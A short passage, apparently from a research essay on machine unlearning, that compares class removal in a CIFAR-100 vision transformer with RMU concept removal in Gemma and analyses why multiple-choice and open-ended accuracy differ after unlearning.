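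The claim that more classes allow smaller edits therefore has no direct equivalent for facts. Vocabulary size is a poor substitute for class count, because most tokens are not plausible answers to a given question. Pochinkov and Schoots also removed two classes from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, and accuracy on the other classes fell by less than half a percentage point. They did not repeat the edit with a different number of classes.

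The number of rival answers can still be studied in language models, because an experimenter can change it without changing the model. After RMU, Gemma answered 43.4% of multiple-choice questions about a removed concept correctly, but only 7.3% of open-ended ones. Guessing explains part of the gap. If Gemma guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't recognise the answer, it recognised about 25% of the answers, more than three times the open-ended figure.

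The rest of the gap may come from the larger number of competing answers, as with image classes, but an open-ended question also requires the model to produce the answer without being given it.
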